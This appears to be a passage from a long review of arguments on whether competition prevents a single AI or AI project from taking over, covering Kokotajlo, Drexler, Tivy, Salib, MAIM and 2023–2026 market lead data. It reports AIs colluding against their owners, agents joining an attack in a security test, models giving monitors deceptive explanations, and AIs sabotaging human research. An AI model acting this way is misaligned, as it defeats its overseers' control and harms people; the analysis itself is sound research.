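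The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Wu's student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) uses this case to argue that a small lead is usually not enough to do so. Bostrom, however, argues that uncertainty and internal disagreements hold human organizations back from using a decisive advantage, and might not hold back an AI. The American monopoly is therefore better evidence about governments than about an AI acting on its own. It is also limited evidence about decisive advantages, since the United States had few bombs in the first years after the war.

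### Can a lead survive a slow takeoff?

Kokotajlo tried to show that one project could gain control even if Christiano was right. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw a more than 30% chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

He argued from military history that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes sent back 30 years would be limited only by their ammunition. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months.

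A project could get such a lead even if its rivals together discovered far more. In Kokotajlo's model, a project either publishes or hoards each discovery it makes. Everyone can use the published discoveries, but only the leader can use the leader's secrets, so the leader can have access to more ideas than anyone else.

Kokotajlo also doubted that spies and leaks would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He did not think the leader would have to sell its technology to survive, since DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

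In the discussion under the post, Christiano defended the claim about trade by arguing that companies let others use their technology because the payments fund more research, so a company that refused to sell would have less money than its competitors and fall behind. Kokotajlo thought that investors could support a secretive leader for a few years. That might be hard during rapid growth, because investors who were rich one year could be poor compared with those of the next. But a government could tax the growing economy to fund a secret project, and a company can sell the use of an AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

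They also disagreed about whether rivals would unite. Kokotajlo believed that AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking to one another, so it would be hard to pool. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength, and pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could gang up on the strongest but usually don't. This weakens the claim that everyone would combine against the leader, but it doesn't make a single winner much more likely, because two or three nearly equal coalitions are already a multipolar outcome.

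Kokotajlo's scenario contains an arithmetic error. He equates the leader's reduced advantage of six months to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo found a more serious error himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rivals discover 30 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If faster research lets them discover 300 a year, they need less than four months, and the leader would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

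He compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project relies entirely on its own secret research, as in the top row of the table, where the lag stays at four months. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind represents published research, which speeds up the follower as much as the leader.

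Kokotajlo said that the corrected argument led "to something close to the opposite conclusion", because a takeoff spread across many projects automatically shortens the leader's advantage. He still thought a single winner was possible, and that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to win. He also suggested that a company could gain control of its government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than war.

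The correction is a strong reply to the assumption that faster progress always helps the leader. But it is reassuring only to the extent that the leader's progress comes from published work. If a company used its best AI only for its own research, more and more of its acceleration would come from a source that rivals did not share.

Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, goes further and claims that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", though it also warns that China is still in the race. Rivalry between companies offers little protection against a government that can take over all the AI companies in its territory.

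### Many AIs that check one another

The arguments so far assume that each project builds one powerful AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead expected developers to build many specialized services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might design computer chips, while another tests software. Together they could do everything a general AI could, including developing new services.

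In Drexler's account, recursive self-improvement happens across an industry. Developers use AI tools to design, train and test better AI tools, and no single system has to rewrite itself. By the time someone could build a superintelligent agent with its own goals, other people would already have very capable AI services they could use to detect and resist it.

Drexler was right that AI would become a tool for AI research. But the leading developers have built general-purpose models, which they increasingly sell as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted this in 2016, arguing that agents would be more useful than passive tools and would therefore outcompete them. Even with specialized services, there could be a single winner if one company owned the best ones.

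*The Anti-Singularity*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. It argues that if intelligence has no general theory, AIs will have to master each field by trial and error, and people will look after a "diverse garden" of AIs adapted to different tasks. A commenter asked why people would still be the ones looking after them. The post opens with an example of a general AI model writing a specialized program to play the video game *Doom*, so a general AI could apparently manage the specialized AIs too.

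In "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else", a 2023 essay in *Wired*, the scientist and science-fiction writer David Brin proposes deliberately making AIs compete, with rewards for those that expose one another's misconduct. He observes that people have limited the power of kings, priests and companies by setting powerful people against one another in courts, markets, elections and science. For example, someone who faces a clever and aggressive lawyer hires another lawyer.

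For this to work, each AI needs a stable identity, because nobody can punish a program that copies itself and starts again under a new name. Brin suggests that AIs should register an identity tied to specific hardware, and that people and businesses should refuse to deal with any that haven't. His proposal is a way to make competition effective, so it doesn't show that competition will prevent a single winner without such rules. The AIs must also be close enough in ability to understand what the others are doing, since one 400 times as capable as its rivals might have little trouble deceiving them.

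Wu also expects AIs to punish those that break agreed rules, and gives several reasons why a leader's rivals might survive. Small teams might develop powerful AI in secret. The leader could run into diminishing returns, which would let the others catch up. And rivals only need to be able to stop someone else from taking over the world, which Wu thinks usually takes less time than becoming able to do it themselves. That is plausible for some technologies but not for all. No country found a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union protected itself by building its own.

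Wu's argument from energy is weaker. Wu estimates that the AlphaGo system that played the board game Go in 2016 used more than 164,000 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Energy needs could slow the leader, but they would also slow its rivals, and they might favour whoever owned the most power stations.

### Deals between AIs and splits within one

Rivalry between AIs would not prevent a takeover if the AIs could reach an agreement. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AIs jointly breaking with their human owners and forming a coalition, which he compares to a coup or revolution. If the coalition lasted, it would be a singleton even though no member could take over alone.

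The number of AIs in use is a poor measure of competition. Hundreds of companies might use copies of the same model, and copies with the same goals might cooperate easily, even if their owners were competitors.

Drexler thought developers could prevent collusion by training AIs differently, giving them different information, keeping them from communicating, and resetting them after each task. A conspiracy among many AIs also fails if one of them reports it, as Brin hopes some would. Drexler's precautions suit services that answer one question at a time, but they are harder to apply to agents that must remember their work and talk to other agents to do their jobs.

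*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in Palladium magazine by its editor-at-large, Wolf Tivy, makes nearly the opposite argument. Tivy thinks even a single AI could not stay united after taking over the world. It would need specialized parts to run its armies, industries and cities, and these would develop conflicting interests. It might also have to try out competing plans, each with its own supporters and resources. Tivy imagines an AI whose data centres in the east and west of the United States end up in an armed dispute. An outside enemy can hold such factions together, but a world ruler would not have one.

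Tivy's evidence comes mainly from human minds and governments, which change their values and split into factions. AIs may be different because developers can copy them exactly, though copies that learned from different experiences could still diverge.

He also cites results in mathematical logic, including Gödel's and Löb's theorems, to argue that no system can fully predict its own behaviour, and that AIs therefore cannot prove to one another that they will cooperate. But these theorems do not rule out reliable deals between AIs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, considers programs that can read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate too. It uses Löb's theorem to show that two such programs do cooperate. The result applies to simple programs with unlimited time to search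 for proofs, so it doesn't show that real AIs could make such deals.

A bigger problem for Tivy's argument is that if a common enemy keeps factions united, an AI would have a reason to stay united until it had beaten its last rival, and would split only afterwards. His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that one AI could rule forever, but little reason to doubt that it could win. Tivy expects competition among AIs to continue without a permanent ruler, but he still writes that if artificial general intelligence works, "it will cause human extinction".

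## What the AI market shows about leads and rivalry

The competition argument assumes that today's leading developer is only slightly ahead and that its improvements soon reach its rivals. Researchers have tested the first claim on the AI industry of 2024 to 2026, though mostly with models that outsiders can use. The evidence for the second claim is more scattered.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on each day since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

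Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the leading model, but in at least five of them one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed between companies fewer than 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes all 17 as the lead changing hands, and concludes that competition has become much fiercer. The table uses Epoch AI's dates and scores to show some of the longer periods in which a single company led.

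| Company | Leading models | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 – February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June – September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 – March 2025 | 194 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | April – November 2025 | 216 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | March – June 2026 | 96 |

The lag between companies is therefore often longer than seven weeks. Google took 98 days to pass o1 and 103 days to pass GPT-5, and Anthropic took 96 days to pass GPT-5.4 Pro, but OpenAI passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days. Even three months is short compared with GPT-4's lead. A company that falls behind can also recover. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic had gone more than a year without the lead when its Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026.

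Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is less than four weeks of progress. Epoch AI counts even the smallest increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. This weakens the claim about seven weeks but not the competition argument, because it means the best models are sometimes too close to rank.

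In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, Brad DeLong reasons that if the top model's lead over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages mean little because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary, and moving it would change them. His conclusion is also about which companies will make money, and a market can be competitive for years before one company pulls ahead.

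GPT-4's long lead did not give OpenAI lasting control even of the AI market. However, GPT-4 could do very little AI research, so OpenAI could not use it to extend the lead.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. If these models stay close to the frontier, the leading developer cannot stop others from having AI nearly as capable as its own.

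Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

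The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI applied a stricter test, requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cyber attacks instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from tasks a data analyst could do to tasks for experts. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

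AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. In one of these, a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release, so V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

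The table lists these estimates alongside an Epoch AI estimate for Chinese models in general. Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 is American.

| Comparison | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January – May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber attacks | Released January – September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
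| Open-weight and closed models, cyber attacks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Followers could keep up with faster progress only if the lag shrank, and the estimates disagree about whether it is shrinking. It fell on AISI's cyber tests and rose slightly on the ECI, but both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

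The ECI may understate the lag, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a new software-engineering test that could not have been in its training data.

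### How knowledge reaches rivals

Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers to build a new laboratory. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Hiring matters because much of what AI researchers know has never been written down. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the researcher Tom Reed gives examples such as judging which ideas are worth testing and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Reed argues that these skills will be hard for AI to learn. They would be equally hard for rivals to pick up from a leaked document. Companies also share suppliers such as Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several of the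 leading developers.

A competitor's publication can spread an idea even when its inventor keeps the details secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain the training method, but it had shown that the approach worked, so competitors knew which approach to pursue. Four months later DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, along with its parameters and a description of how to train such a model that others could follow.

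The most direct way to copy a rival is distillation. A company sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. Transformer reports that distillation can in effect multiply smaller companies' computing power severalfold, and that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicit distillation.

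Distillation can transfer what a model does, but not the methods its developer used to train it or will use to train the next one. Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. Above all, a rival cannot query a model it has no access to, so distillation helps rivals stay close only to the models the leader sells access to.

### Who has the chips

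Followers can often match an older model with far less computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the difference is large enough to suggest that catching up takes much less computing power than leading.

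That advantage may matter less once AI does most of the research. Suppose two companies have the same model, but one has ten times as many chips. It can run ten times as many AI researchers, and its rival cannot close that gap by copying software. If the parallelization penalty (λ) were 0.5, the larger workforce would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast, but that could still be decisive if it lasted.

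A few American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, own much of the world's AI computing power, and other developers rent from them. Transformer reports that the leading AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars on computing, which very few newcomers could afford. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

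This concentration of chips is a problem for the argument that many small developers will keep the leaders in check. It is less of a problem for the claim that no single company will win, since several of the companies with the most chips are competing with one another. But concentration also makes it easier for a government to decide which companies can keep competing. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US government directive.

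### Models that outsiders cannot use

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test, and developers do not always release their best ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners in the Project Glasswing programme had already been using it to find and fix bugs.

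*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, estimates that Mythos Preview's gain in ECI score over Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, equaled more than eight months of progress at the usual rate. But Epoch AI's data on the lead list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, and OpenAI was the official leader that spring, even though Anthropic may well have had the stronger model.

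Companies keep some models internal. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026, and had released none of them when METR published its study of the company on 5 November. By then Model 2 was more than three months old. If no public model had matched it, an open-weight developer four months behind the public frontier was at least seven months behind Anthropic.

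OpenAI also has unreleased models. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report on both companies. Business Today's summary of the report, *'Stop training new models'*, says the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. Because both companies have secret models, outsiders can't tell whether the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger or smaller than the rankings suggest. Developers who depend on copying public models are more likely to be further behind than the rankings suggest.

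The gap could also grow without anyone outside noticing. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes a debate inside the companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, the public frontier would stop moving and followers would catch up to it, but distillation would no longer help them go further. The measured lag would fall towards zero while the real lag grew.

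Hanson and Christiano expected secrecy on this scale to be too expensive, but Anthropic and OpenAI have compromised by selling good models and keeping better ones for themselves. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. This is a loose guess and doesn't compare AI companies with one another, but it suggests that even a public model is worth more to a company with enough chips to run it on a large scale.

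The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed closing this gap by law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require the developer to release the model publicly for at least 90 days first. He wants to give people time to find safety problems, but the rule would also let rivals use and imitate each model before its developer could use it to help build the next one.

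Anthropic also protects the knowledge behind its models. METR had access to internal data for its study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both a commercial and a safety reason in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the information commercially sensitive and wrote that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

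The redactions are good evidence that a leader will keep important discoveries to itself, as Kokotajlo's model assumes. They also suggest that Anthropic expects rivals to be able to copy these discoveries quickly if they learn of them. How long the advantage lasts therefore depends on how well the company keeps its secrets, and its employees can still leave for competitors.

### Whether AIs check one another

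Brin hoped that rival AIs would expose one another's misconduct, but there is little evidence yet about whether they would. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined the same attack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

The incident involved only copies of one model, so it is weak evidence about how rivals would behave. Copies share their training, so whatever leads one to join an attack is likely to lead others to join too. A competitor's AI would have had different training and an owner with a reason to want the attack exposed, but whether it would have reported the attack is unknown.

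Developers already use AI systems to monitor their own agents. METR has published preliminary results from a test of whether such monitors can catch an agent working on a hidden side task, and whether the agent can evade them. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the Axios report, the most advanced internal models sometimes give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. If so, a monitor needs to check an agent's actions as well as its stated reasons, and may need to be nearly as capable as the agent to understand it.

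There is better evidence that people can use one AI to defend against others. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners started using Mythos Preview, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. Epoch AI thinks AI probably found many of them. Once the software's owners fix these flaws, attackers with similar models can no longer exploit them.

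This defence works only if the defenders get the better model first. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download equally capable ones and strip out their safeguards. A shorter lag makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead of the rest, but leaves less time to fix the flaws.

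## Whether catastrophe limits itself or competition makes it worse

When AI developers stay close behind one another, none of them can easily take over the world. But AI could do great harm without a takeover, and a close race gives every developer a reason to hurry. Competition could therefore prevent a singleton without keeping people safe. Some critics of the Singularity are optimistic about both, because they expect runaway AI development to provoke reactions that stop it.

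### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to deter one another from building AI that could dominate all other states. If one state came close, its rivals would have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, because that state could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since every state can foresee this, none dares to try. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because an attack would bring a devastating response.

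The attacks could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its data or degrade its training, so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, a state could openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

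The argument assumes that rivals would notice a dangerous project in time, could stop it, and would accept the consequences of trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying and sabotage are easy enough that MAIM is already the default, without any treaty. To spy on most companies' projects, a state needs only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and a large one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build. They conclude that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would fail, because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for it to finish. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it.

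The weakest assumption is that states would accept the consequences. The precedents in *Superintelligence Strategy* include Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States acted on neither, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981, and Iran, whose centrifuges the Stuxnet computer worm damaged, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues give Stuxnet as their model for covert sabotage, but it only delayed Iran's programme.

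Rivals might also fail to notice in time. An intelligence explosion in software could happen in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, and its start would be less obvious than a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest clear warnings about how a state would respond, and inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. These measures would help, but states would have to agree on them, so MAIM depends on some of the cooperation it is supposed to make unnecessary.

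If MAIM works, it prevents a singleton by keeping nuclear powers ready to attack one another's infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues call it only "potentially stable" and do not want the standoff to last for decades.

### An AI with reasons not to improve itself

AIs might avoid building more capable successors. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an improved AI might not share the original's goals. If it didn't, it would threaten the original in the same way that a superhuman AI could threaten people. Peter Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act. The usual assumption is that AIs would improve themselves. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to do so probably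 will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

An AI could try to avoid this problem by training its successor with the same rewards that its own developers used. Salib argues that this would not be enough, because AIs often learn goals that differ from what earned the reward. In one experiment he describes, an AI in a virtual world got rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, and keys were always scarce during training. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless.

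Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. To the first AI, the successor is wasting metal that could be bent. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of parameters and transfer them to the successor. AI researchers do not know how to do this either.

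According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor (giving it the same goals). The table shows the six possible orders and how dangerous to people Salib initially considers each one.

| First ability | Second | Third | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | See risk | Align | Improves, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
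| Improve | Align | See risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk | Improve | Align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk | Align | Improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align | See risk | Improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align | Improve | See risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The last two orders would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI, and in that case people would probably solve alignment soon.

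Readers of a shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum objected that many improvements carry little risk. An AI could move to faster processors, add a search engine, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. It could also change itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib answers that the safer upgrades are less likely to transform an AI's abilities, and that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore a backup.

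The objection is stronger than Salib allows. In the growth models, more copies and faster thinking are enough to increase research effort, so these upgrades could greatly speed up AI research without changing any AI's goals. That research could also solve alignment, which would end the pause.

Competition also weakens the argument, because if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the last one can still build it, and an AI that expects this gains little by refusing. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and there would be few of them at first. They might also stop human researchers from building better AI by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. That could prevent a superintelligence, but only because people had already lost control of their own research.

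AI systems now help to build their successors and show no sign of the reluctance that Salib predicts. This doesn't refute his argument, which is about AIs that pursue their own goals, and he accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves. But it makes such reluctance less relevant as a check on current AI development, in which companies decide when to train the next model.

### Unemployment and collapse

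The writer Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that automation could prevent a Singularity by reducing consumer demand. In his account, machines could do most routine jobs long before a Singularity. Millions of people would then lose their wages and buy less, and companies would have little reason to invest in the technology needed to reach one.

Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and spend 90% of it, while business owners receive 40% and spend half. Consumption is then 74% of national income. If automation shifts half of the wages to the owners, consumption falls to 62%, a drop of about 16%. No single company can prevent this. A company that automates keeps everything it saves on wages, while the lost spending is spread across the whole economy.

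However, the owners receive the lost wages as profit and can spend them on data centres, robots and power stations, so total demand need not fall. Ford replies that investment only makes sense if someone eventually buys the products, and that a rich person does not buy a thousand times as many cars or phones as anyone else. This is a serious problem for companies that sell to consumers, but much less of one for governments, because a state that thinks its survival depends on AI can pay for it with taxes or borrowing, as it does for weapons.

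The check might also come too late. Employers take years to replace most of their workers, while an intelligence explosion inside AI companies might take months. Ford did not want to rely on this check. He proposed that governments tax the gains from automation and use the money to replace lost wages, which would keep demand up and let progress continue.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a more general mechanism in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and rules, all of which use resources. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less, until they use more resources than they are worth. The society then has few reserves against an invasion or a run of bad harvests, and it may quickly break up into smaller, simpler units.

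Tainter's best-known example is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself at first, but later emperors had to defend long frontiers with taxes that came mostly from farming. To pay their soldiers, they put less silver in their coins, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to less than 5% silver by about AD 270. Taxes later rose so high that some peasants abandoned their land. Some critics of the Singularity expect modern technology to follow the same course, with each advance costing more than the last until the system that supports research breaks down.

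But AI could make a complex society cheaper to run by doing the work of officials and specialists for the price of electricity. Tainter accepts that a new source of energy can postpone collapse, as fossil fuels did. A society that relied on AI systems it did not understand might be more fragile in other ways, but this is speculation. The theory also doesn't predict when collapse will happen. Rome declined over centuries, so even if Tainter is right that complexity leads to collapse, AI could far surpass people first.

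Tainter also thinks rivalry keeps states from simplifying in time. A country that simplified alone would risk domination by its neighbours, so all of them keep adding complexity even when it brings little benefit. He therefore expects any future collapse to be global.

Mass unemployment or the collapse of civilization might prevent a Singularity, but each would itself be a disaster. Ford's and Tainter's arguments support the claim that the Singularity is unlikely only by giving reasons to expect a different catastrophe, so they offer little comfort to someone who hopes to show that AI is not dangerous.

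### The race to be first

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. A ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. He also thought that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman AI would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous version.

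History only partly supports Vinge. Nobody is known to have cloned a human, and most countries have given up biological weapons. But cloning offers a state little advantage, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned them. States seem to find such promises easiest to keep when they would gain little by breaking them.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this concern into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each must decide how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these variables:

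- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and μ (mu). A large μ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.
- e is enmity. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

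Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader's skill exceeds the runner-up's by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected value of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

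The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader chooses complete safety.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again with a maximum of 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Two teams, skill unknown | Two teams, skill known | Five teams, skill unknown | Five teams, skill known |
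|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 22% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more information, because teams that know they are close have a reason to cut safety further. Disaster is less likely when skill matters more. Raising μ, the weight given to skill, from 1 to 4 lowers the chance of disaster in a race between two hostile teams that know each other's skill from 67% to 23%, because the leader usually has a bigger margin.

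Nobody knows the real values of e and μ, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out agreements between teams and treats safety only as a disadvantage, although a company with an unsafe product can lose customers or face lawsuits. Its finding about information applies to information about skill. If teams could instead check one another's safety, they might all be able to agree to slow down.

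The biggest assumption is that the first powerful AI decides everything. Critics who expect several comparable AIs deny this, and if they are right, coming second is not so bad, e is low, and there is much less reason to take risks. But teams act on what they believe, so leaders who wrongly expect a single winner will cut safety just as much as if they were right.

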